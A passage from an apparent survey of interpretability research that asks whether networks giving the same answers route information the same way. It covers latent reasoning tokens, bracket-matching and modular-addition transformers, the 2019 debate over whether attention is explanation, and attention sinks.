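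Liang and Pan trained models on sequences of up to 32 numbers. With modulus 48, the model with latent tokens scored 91.1%, compared with 45.6% for a model without reasoning steps and 100% for one that wrote them out. With the prime modulus 41, the model with latent tokens scored 8.7%, compared with 5.4% without reasoning steps and 100% with written steps, and the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded from the latent tokens.

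The same division appeared in a task without arithmetic, in which the model applies a series of functions to one of 50 states. On long problems, the latent tokens held late intermediate results when some of the functions merged states, but these traces disappeared when every function kept all 50 states distinct.

### What the training supervises

On Llama, step-level matching made models more dependent on their latent tokens. Under Cui and colleagues' noise, Coconut and CODI kept 56% and 49% of their GSM8K accuracy, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which use step-level matching, kept 18% and 13%. This difference disappears on GPT-2, where CODI kept 20% and Coconut kept 11%, the least of the four. This may be because Llama, the stronger model, can answer more GSM8K questions directly, so it can rely less on its latent tokens unless training discourages it.

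Step-level matching also doesn't guarantee that a model depends on its latent tokens, as SIM-CoT kept 97.6% on ProsQA with Llama. Dependence isn't a sign of better reasoning either, since CoLaR was the most sensitive to its latent tokens on ProsQA and the least accurate method on GSM8K. Aswal and colleagues similarly argue that forcing a model to depend on latent tokens does not show that the tokens carry out faithful reasoning. Changing the order and content of Coconut's training examples can also make it depend on its latent tokens, without any training target for the tokens themselves.

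In a CODI-style model, the endpoint-matching term may not be what puts intermediate results into the latent tokens. When Liang and Pan removed this term, the latent tokens still held the last intermediate result on 31-step problems. When they also removed the loss that trains the teacher to write out its steps, the latent tokens no longer reliably held that result. The student shares the teacher's weights, so training the teacher to write out the steps also changes the student. The matching term can still greatly affect accuracy, as Shen and colleagues' GSM8K results show, even if the teacher's training determines what the latent tokens contain.

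## Do networks that give the same answers use attention in the same way?

Networks that give the same answers can use attention very differently, but training produces some routes more often than others. Small transformers trained to match brackets reach nearly perfect accuracy with attention patterns that differ from one another almost as much as random ones do. On some other tasks, networks that start from different random weights end up with nearly the same routes. Designers of most models do not intend a particular route, although designers of latent reasoning models do.

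### Matching brackets

A Dyck language consists of all strings of correctly nested brackets, usually of several types, such as "([])" but not "([)]". In a bounded Dyck language, the nesting cannot go deeper than a fixed limit. To predict the next bracket, a model must determine the type of the most recent bracket still open, because only that one can be closed next. A program can do this by keeping the open brackets in a stack and checking the top one. In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported that transformers trained on such languages had attention patterns resembling a stack.

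In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen and colleagues worked out what attention must look like in an optimal two-layer transformer, assuming that the first layer encodes only the type and depth of each bracket. Their proof borrows from the pumping lemma, a tool of formal language theory that works by repeating part of a string.

Suppose the second layer is updating the last bracket in a string. Inserting $n$ copies of a matched pair such as "[]" earlier in the string does not change which brackets may come next. After the first layer all the copies look alike, so each adds the same amount to the head's weighted sum. Let $N$ be the weighted sum of value vectors over the rest of the string and $Z$ the sum of its weights, both before the softmax rescaling. The head's output is then

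$$\frac{N + n\,p}{Z + n\,c}, \qquad p = w_{\text{open}}v_{\text{open}} + w_{\text{close}}v_{\text{close}}, \qquad c = w_{\text{open}} + w_{\text{close}} .$$

As $n$ grows, the output approaches $p/c$ regardless of which brackets are still open. A model with $p \neq 0$ therefore can't reliably identify the open brackets in long strings. If $p = 0$, the inserted pairs shrink the output without changing its direction, and normalization can restore the output's length.

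So the contributions of the opening and closing brackets in every matched pair must cancel. Value vectors do not depend on which token is attending, so the contributions cancel for every attending token only if the ratio of attention on the opening bracket to attention on the closing bracket is always the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition, and they prove that it is necessary and sufficient for a two-layer model of this kind to predict optimally on strings of any length.

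The condition allows many attention patterns because it fixes how attention is split within each pair but not how much each pair gets. Uniform attention can satisfy it. If a bracket and its partner have opposite value vectors, then in "([]" the last two brackets cancel and the output is one third of the value vector of "(". A head that concentrates on brackets at the current depth can also satisfy the condition. These heads produce different outputs, unlike heads whose weights differ only within the null space, but the models make the same predictions.

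Wen and colleagues then trained transformers in the standard way from 40 random initializations. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns typically did not look like a stack. Two versions of the standard network scored 2.20 and 2.27 on a measure of how much attention patterns vary between training runs, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers constrained the first layer to the simple encoding assumed in the theory, the variation fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the first layer, which can encode the brackets in many ways and so force the second layer to read them differently.

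Models with more balanced attention also generalized better, and adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss improved predictions on strings longer than those in training. Someone looking for a stack in the attention patterns would have missed this property.

### Agreement on familiar inputs only

Networks may also agree on every kind of input seen in training and disagree elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings of one bracket type were correctly nested. They left out of the training data all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so two rules fit the data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the nesting, while the Equal-Count rule only checks whether the two totals match.

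All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the kind used in training. On the kind left out of training, most networks' answers roughly followed one of the two rules. A few single-layer networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) instead judged these strings by their first symbol. Single-layer networks never learned Nested, while networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the weight decay and the random seed.

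A network's attention on familiar strings helped predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention from the end-of-string marker separates positions where closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow Nested on the unfamiliar strings. Both rules give the same answers on familiar strings, so those answers could not have helped predict which rule a network would follow.

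The same heads did not necessarily carry out the rule. Li and colleagues replaced every attention pattern with a uniform one. This lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar strings in networks whose heads always favoured the violating positions. It raised accuracy in networks with a more common type of head, which favours violations only if the string also ends on one. That type of head was a sign that a network followed the nesting rule, even though the head interfered with the rule.

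Replacing the networks' attention with uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, which fits Wen and colleagues' proof that uniform attention can be enough. The effects of this replacement on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. An attention pattern that seems dispensable on the training distribution may therefore matter a great deal on other strings.

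### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Networks can be tested on every possible input to this task, so there is less concern that they agree only on the inputs tested. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with modulus 59 and found two algorithms that use attention differently.

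Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. Trigonometry turns this into products of coordinates,

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb ,$$

and attention can compute products, because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply their value vectors. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which needs no more than uniform attention. The average is

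$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

which points in half the direction of the sum, or exactly opposite if the first cosine is negative. The feed-forward block then doubles the angle, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, and the doubling removes the ambiguity between opposite directions.

On a 12-hour clock, 8 lies at 240° and 6 at 180°. The Clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two points, which lies at 210°, 0.87 of the way from the center to the rim. It then doubles 210°, which also gives 420°.

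The midpoint method fails for opposite points. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, as do 2 and 8, so the network cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is weak when the inputs are nearly opposite. The Clock algorithm's score lacks the first factor. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

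Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed to be uniform. They measured how similarly the score responds to small changes in the two input embeddings (gradient symmetricity) and how little the correct answer's score depends on $a - b$ (distance irrelevance). They also measured accuracy after removing all but three circles of the embeddings.

| Measure | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
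|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings must respond identically to changes in either. The ordinary network responds differently, so it does not rely on the sum alone. In the uniform network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores that a single circle produces, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

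These two networks have different architectures, so comparing them does not by itself show that one architecture can learn both algorithms. Zhong and colleagues therefore mixed uniform and ordinary attention in proportions set by a number $\alpha$, from 0 (all uniform) to 1 (all ordinary). Among runs with 100% validation accuracy, low $\alpha$ gave Pizza networks and high $\alpha$ gave Clock networks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks.

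These results describe only the runs in which the embeddings formed circles. Circles appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks used embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future study.

### Are the two algorithms really different?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza networks are much more alike than earlier work suggested. It claims that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. In a Pizza network, for example, one group with frequency 15 responds to numbers about four apart, since $59/15 \approx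 3.93$. Several groups with different spacings together single out one answer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and claimed that the two kinds of network implement the same algorithm through equivalent representations. They start from the finding that the input to a neuron in the first layer is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi^L) + \cos(wb + \phi^R),$$

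where $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are fixed shifts for that neuron. Their theorem covers all the neurons that share one value of $w$. If the two shifts are equal in each neuron, the neurons' inputs together form a flat disc, the one that the Pizza algorithm uses. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

Such neurons cannot produce a Clock, because each neuron's input is a sum of one function of $a$ and one function of $b$, whereas adding angles requires products. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock by assumption, and the case against it depends on experiments showing that neurons in trained networks have this form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found the same disc in both, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance.

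They also trained 703 models and recorded which pair of inputs activated a randomly chosen neuron most strongly. The maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between distributions, was 0.0237 between uniform and ordinary attention, or 0.0181 with an alternative way of locating each neuron's activity. A network without attention that simply adds the two embeddings was 0.097 from uniform attention and 0.124 from ordinary attention. The difference between the two attention types was statistically significant but small.

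This evidence concerns what the neurons receive after attention. It does not establish that attention works the same way in both networks, and the gradients suggest that it does not. If the ordinary network used only the sum of the embeddings, its gradient symmetricity would be close to 100%, but it is 33%. The two findings are compatible because the representations describe the network on its 59 × 59 real inputs, while the gradients describe its response to small changes in the embeddings that no real input produces. Two networks can therefore produce very similar inputs to their neurons and still differ in how attention computes them. All of this work concerns modular addition, a limit that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge.

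### An algorithm that the network did not use

The Clock and Pizza algorithms came from studying networks. Researchers can also start from a textbook formula and test whether a network follows its steps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to read a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. The formula is

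$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

For $N = 500$, $B = 7$ and $D = 2$, the calculation is to divide 500 by $7^2 = 49$, which gives about 10.2, round down to 10, and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 3. Three 10-layer networks trained from different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were absent from training.

The networks seemed to contain the formula's intermediate results. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's hidden states. At the token for $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, the probes recovered $B^D$ perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in $N/B^D$ and in its rounded value. The final answer was easiest to predict late in the network, at the positions that produce the output. One would expect this order if the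 network worked through the formula.

However, some of these quantities were almost as easy to predict from untrained networks. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained at most half of the variance, so the predictions were not due only to correlation with the inputs. A random network already mixes its inputs in enough ways for a regression to extract such quantities.

Darade and Thorat first tested what the output positions took from the $D$ token by blocking their attention to it in different sets of layers. Accuracy fell to 73% when they blocked it in the first two layers and to 32% when they blocked it in every layer, but was still 99.75% when they blocked it only in the last six. The output thus depended mostly on what these positions took from the $D$ token in early layers, although the quotient was easiest to predict slightly later and remained so in deeper layers.

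They then used activation patching. While the network worked on one problem, they replaced only the key and value vectors that the output positions read from the $D$ token with those from a second problem. If the token passed on a quotient such as $N/B^D$, the answer should change whenever the second problem had a different $N$, $B$ or $D$. When only $N$ or only $B$ differed, the network gave the original answer every time. When only $D$ differed, it gave the second problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the patch could change the answer, but the output used the $D$ token only to determine which digit to report, and the quotient there had no effect.

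Darade and Thorat found the remaining routes by searching backward from the output and keeping only the attention links whose removal lowered accuracy. About 20% of the candidate links were enough for 93.40% accuracy. In these reduced networks, $N$, $B$ and $D$ took mostly separate routes to the output positions and combined only there.

The three networks used nearly the same routes. Of the 18 links between positions that the search found in any of them, 17 appeared in all three. This count ignores layers, and the networks differed more in which layers they used. When the experimenters patched the $D$ token in the second layer alone, two networks gave the second problem's answer about 80% of the time and the third only 43%, so the third network spread the same reading over more layers.

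Darade and Thorat deliberately keep their claim narrow. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network might still compute something like the formula at those positions. Their search also does not show that the routes it found are the only sufficient ones, and Méloux and colleagues' enumeration of sub-networks is a reason for caution. Still, their result is clear evidence that a network can give the same answers as a formula and contain the formula's intermediate results without passing them to the positions that produce the answer.

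### When training keeps choosing the same route

Training can produce the same solution each time even when many solutions are equally good. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the source of the earlier example of two heads that can split their work in different ways, also studies trained heads. In its main experiment, a one-layer model with three heads predicts a token that depends on the previous 12. Those 12 tokens form three groups of four, which differ in how strongly they influence the prediction target.

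For a simplified version with one position per group, let $s_{k,j}$ be the weight that head $k$ gives to position $j$, let $V_k$ be its value matrix and let $A_j$ be the true influence of position $j$. The model predicts perfectly whenever

$$\sum_k s_{k,j}\,V_k = A_j \quad \text{for every position } j .$$

Many mixed attention patterns satisfy this, but training consistently gave each head its own group. The heads began with uniform attention. By step 60, all three had shifted their attention to the most influential group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group.

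The analysis uses the simplified version and assumes infinitely small training steps. If the heads start out nearly identical, they all move toward the most influential position, because attending to it reduces the loss fastest. Later, one head moves toward the second position. On the way, it could settle on a mixture that gives the second position a weight of $\beta$ and the first a weight of $1-\beta$. With the value matrix $A_2/\beta$, this head supplies $A_2$ at the second position but also adds an unwanted $\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}A_2$ at the first. The other heads, which still attend to the first position, can subtract this unwanted term. Every nonzero $\beta$ therefore gives the same predictions and loss.

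The departing head's slight attention to positions that have no influence on the outcome breaks the tie. Softmax requires the head to give these positions some attention. A theorem in the paper shows that, under conditions on the starting point, this attention drives the head's weight on the first position to zero, leaving all of its weight on the second. Without attention to irrelevant positions, this mechanism would be absent. All the mixtures have equally low loss, so the selection comes from the way training moves through the weights.

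The pattern held when the experimenters changed the optimizer, the initial scale of the weights and the strengths of the groups, but it has limits. When all the heads started out identical, they stayed identical and learned only the most influential group. When the groups overlapped, several sparse solutions existed, and the initial weights influenced which one training reached. With too little data, training passed through fewer stages. A model trained on 600 samples concentrated on the first two groups and gave the third very little attention.

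### How far the preference can be trusted

A tendency for training to favor certain networks is weaker than identifiability, because it holds only for most of the networks that a particular procedure produces. Changing the architecture, the data or the initialization may change which networks training favors without changing which networks fit.

One theory of such preferences comes from Bayesian statistics. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use a quantity called the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which is low when many changes to a network's weights barely raise the loss. For two solutions $A$ and $B$ and $n$ training examples, the log of the odds in favour of $A$ is approximately

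$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n ,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are their losses per example. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient wins. With a million examples and a difference of 1 between the coefficients, the odds are about a million to one. But even a tiny difference in loss would outweigh this preference, because the first term grows in proportion to $n$. An advantage of 0.0001 per example adds 100 to the log odds, while the second term adds only about 14.

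Wang and Murfet tested the theory on Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which Nested and Equal-Count fit the training data equally well. They trained 100 networks on the original data, and most learned Equal-Count. Then they added strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so adding them gave no evidence for either rule, but all 100 networks trained on the new data learned Equal-Count. As the theory predicts, the added strings raised the learning coefficient of the Nested solutions and hardly affected the others.

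Adding a different set of strings, also ones on which the two rules agree, had the opposite effect. Average accuracy on the strings left out of training, scored by the Nested rule, rose from 0.310 to 0.497. The direction of this shift matched the theory, but the cause was not the intended one. Wang and Murfet chose these strings to raise the learning coefficient of the Equal-Count solutions, but the coefficient fell for both kinds of solution, and fell more for Nested.

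The theory also assumes that ordinary training finds solutions about as often as the Bayesian formula implies. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, with some theoretical and experimental support. One reason for caution is that networks trained on the original data split between the two rules. With so many training examples, the formula would normally favour one rule overwhelmingly unless the two coefficients were almost equal.

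The mix of training data can also change how many heads perform a task. In a small language model with two attention layers, Wang and Murfet varied the loss weight of tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the text. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, learn from such tokens. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. The ordinary model formed one or sometimes two, and quadrupling the weight often produced three. The near absence of induction heads at zero weight is expected, because removing these tokens from the loss changes what the model learns to predict. The difference between one head and three is more relevant to routing, because several heads can share a task that one could perform alone.

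The best way to find out what training tends to produce is therefore to repeat the same training many times and inspect the resulting networks. Even then, the tendency describes the training procedure more reliably than it describes any one network. On the original bracket data, roughly three in ten networks did not learn Equal-Count.

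## What does a high or low attention weight show?

Researchers often cite attention weights as evidence of how a network routed information. A high weight means that one head, at one position, gave a token a large share of its weighted average. That token may still have had no effect on the answer, and a token with a low weight may have affected it. Researchers debated this in 2019 using small text classifiers, and the question has returned with latent reasoning models.

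### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models that put a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM. This type of recurrent network, common before transformers became standard, reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a hidden state for each word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. People often displayed the weights as a heat map over the words, as if the darkest words were responsible for the prediction.

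Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

The first test measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The test compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and the gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. On most datasets, the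 two importance measures agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

Agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. This suggests that the LSTM's weights agreed poorly because a bidirectional LSTM's hidden state at one word can contain information about every other word. A high weight on the state at "waste" is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word "waste".

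For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction. Then, for each input, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and the search often came close to the maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

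The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

In a two-class model, alternative attention weights that give the same prediction are easy to find because they only have to satisfy two equations. They must preserve the single number that determines the prediction, and they must sum to one. The film reviews average 179 tokens, which leaves 177 free directions. The null space allows far less freedom because weights that differ within it must preserve the head's whole output vector.

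Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for every input, whereas a trained component computes them from the input. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace accepted any valid set of weights as an alternative, while Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted a single trained network that produces the alternative weights on every input.

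Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests, all on LSTM models for two-class text classification. The first replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and retrained the model. On two news datasets this made almost no difference. F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned weights on one dataset, and 0.934 and 0.942 on the other. They dropped both datasets from the later tests, because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything.

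The second test measured how much attention varies between training runs. Eight models trained from different random seeds had similar attention weights on short film-review sentences. On the diabetes task, the weights differed widely between seeds for patients without the disease, so finding alternative weights for those patients is less surprising. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data, with both LSTMs and convolutional networks.

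In the third test, a simpler model that processes each token on its own learned to classify texts with its attention weights fixed at the LSTM's values. The table gives F1 scores, and the last row uses weights from the fourth test.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
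| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights identify words that are useful for the task.

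For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a second LSTM that imitates the first one's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each input its loss is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD is half the sum of absolute differences between the two predictions, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the two models' weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. In effect, the adversary is a student that matches its teacher's output with a reward for taking another route.

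The adversaries largely succeeded. Their attention weights diverged from the originals by more than 0.4 on average, yet their F1 scores on the four datasets were 0.775, 0.942, 0.823 and 0.906, about the same as the original models'. Greater divergence lowered F1 to 0.690 on the diabetes task, at a divergence of 0.646, but had very little effect on the short reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that alternatives exist for some tasks, as Jain and Wallace had claimed, but that Jain and Wallace's input-by-input search had made them seem considerably easier to find than they are.

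"Attention is not not Explanation" found that the adversary's weights guided the simple model poorly, and treated this as a sign that those weights are less meaningful. That does not necessarily follow, because the adversary's hidden states can carry information from one word to another and the simple model's cannot. The adversary's weights may accurately describe how it routes information and still guide the simple model poorly.

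Neither side tested a transformer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-class tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training to question answering and natural language inference, but it did not produce different attention, perhaps because these tasks leave less freedom in where attention goes. The failure of one training method does not rule out alternative attention distributions.

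*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the literature that followed. In one study it describes, deleting the words that attention ranked highest changed the model's decision less often than deleting those that gradients ranked highest. Another found that when the input is a single sequence, as in sentiment classification, the attention layer acts like a gate that scales each hidden state, so its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the studies in the dispute mostly examined models that classify text, so it is unclear how far they apply to models that generate it.

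### Weight times value

A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to a head's output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of each weighted value vector, $\lVert a_i v_i\rVert$, where $v_i$ is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream. By this measure, BERT's special tokens contribute little. In a translation model, it gave reasonable alignments between source and target words.

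The lengths of the weighted value vectors do not show whether the vectors cancel. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three tokens whose value vectors are (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). The weighted vectors have lengths of 2, 2 and 0.2, but the first two cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2) and comes entirely from the third token. The contribution weights described earlier, which account for direction, are 0, 0 and 1.

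In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's intervention tests, contribution weights identified critical tokens better than attention-based measures across several models, tasks and datasets. But a token with a contribution of zero can still affect the output. In the example, the first token matters because it cancels the second. If the head dropped the first token and rescaled its other weights to sum to 1, its output would change from (0, 0.2) to about (−3.33, 0.33).

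These measures also cover only one head's output. Later layers may not use what the head adds, or another head may cancel it. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures a head's contribution by the average length of its output vectors, and separately measures its causal effect by setting that output to zero.

### Attention sinks

In most language models, a few tokens receive a large share of the attention almost regardless of the text's content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and the first token is the most common one. A head's weights must sum to 1, so the head must still distribute its full weight when no token is useful to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the first token is unique because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself.

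A sink with a short value vector lets a head do almost nothing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, which bounds the length of a head's output:

$$\lVert \text{output}_t \rVert \le \sum_i a_{t,i}\,\lVert v_i\rVert .$$

If the first token has an attention weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, and no other value vector is longer than 2, the output can be no longer than $0.95 \cdot 0.1 + 0.05 \cdot 2 = 0.195$. The layer then adds very little to the residual stream.

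*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes an attention head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. The head appears to respond only when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. In the example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The paper argues that attention sinks, tokens that draw high attention weight in this way, are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. A very high weight on the first token can therefore mean that the head is inactive at the position attending to it.

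There is some disagreement about whether attention sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the model's output. In a text-generating model, the first token can't encode anything about the rest of the prompt because it attends only to itself. So if every prompt starts with the same marker, that marker's value vectors are the same for every prompt. But sinks also form on image patches later in the sequence, and those can collect information from earlier tokens.

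In GPT-2 and Pythia, it is normal for a single token to receive a fifth of the attention weight, so a weight that large is not a sign that the token is especially important. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) measured the largest attention share at each position in nine versions of these models, using 150 text passages of 128 tokens. The average largest share passed 0.20 within the first 9% to 25% of the layers and peaked between 0.57 and 0.78. Equal attention to all 128 tokens would give each about 0.008.

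Mamba and RWKV process text recurrently, without standard attention, but one can reconstruct how much each earlier token contributes to a position. These contributions also concentrate on a few tokens, though later and more weakly, with peaks between 0.23 and 0.31. In Mamba, a learned gate controls how strongly each token affects the model's memory. The concentration disappeared when Balasubramanian held this gate at its average so that it no longer selected tokens.

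Balasubramanian's explanation starts from the squared distance between a query and a key:

$$\lVert q-k\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot k + \lVert k\rVert^2 .$$

A softmax over negative squared distances is the same as dot-product attention if all keys have the same length, because the squared lengths of the query and keys are then constant and cancel. In all nine models the keys vary in length, so dot-product attention lacks a term that penalizes long keys. For example, with a query of 1 and keys of 1 and 3, the dot product is larger for the key of 3, although the key of 1 matches the query exactly. Balasubramanian calls dot-product attention blind to key magnitude, which is misleading, because lengthening a key that points in the query's direction raises its score.

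Models may concentrate their attention to compensate for this unsuitable score. But a model whose keys all had the same length concentrated its attention just as much, so differences in key length can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that concentration is widespread is stronger than the evidence for this hypothesis about its cause.

### Averages, last layers and relays

A transformer may have hundreds of heads, so many studies average the weights across heads or report a single layer. Either choice can hide a route that information takes through the network. Suppose that one of a layer's 12 heads gives the latent tokens an attention mass of 0.8 and the other 11 give them 0.01 each. The average is about 0.076, which makes the latent tokens look unimportant even if that one head supplies all the information needed for the answer.

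The last layer is a particularly poor place to look for how attention routed the information, because the answer position may already have collected what it needs. In Darade and Thorat's digit-reading networks, for example, the output positions read the digit position mostly in the early layers. The last layer can also behave differently from the others. Balasubramanian found that attention became much less concentrated in the final layer of the two largest GPT-2 models.

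Relaying information through other tokens can also hide its route. In the blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a small transformer received a row of one-bit memory cells and an address, and had to output the bit at that address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was reading the right cell.

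When the memory was small, the attention maps showed how the model looked up a cell. One layer collected the address, and the next attended sharply to the addressed cell. With a larger memory, the final query barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Activation patching showed that the bit's value moved from its cell to the output position over several layers. The attention maps alone would have suggested that the model was not looking up the cell.

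Some methods combine the weights from all layers to try to account for relays. Attention flow, for example, treats the weights as the capacities of links between positions in successive layers and calculates how much can flow from each input token to the output. Bibal and colleagues report a proof that attention flows, unlike raw attention weights, are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors. But attention flow does not use the value vectors, so a sink with a tiny value vector can appear to carry a lot of information.

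### Attention as evidence that a model uses its latent tokens

Recent papers on latent reasoning still use attention weights to argue that a model relies on its latent tokens. *MUX* does so for Llama 3.2 1B trained on maths word problems. It measures last-layer attention at five positions just before the answer, which are a marker that ends the latent reasoning and the tokens "The", "answer", "is" and ":". The lift is the attention mass on the latent tokens divided by the share they would get if attention were uniform:

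$$\text{lift} = \frac{A}{K/N},$$

where $A$ is the attention mass on the $K$ latent tokens and $N$ is the number of preceding tokens.

| Positions | *MUX* lift | CODI lift | Problems on which *MUX* gave more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.633 | 0.542 | 85.1% |
| Final colon only | 0.544 | 0.295 | 91.8% |

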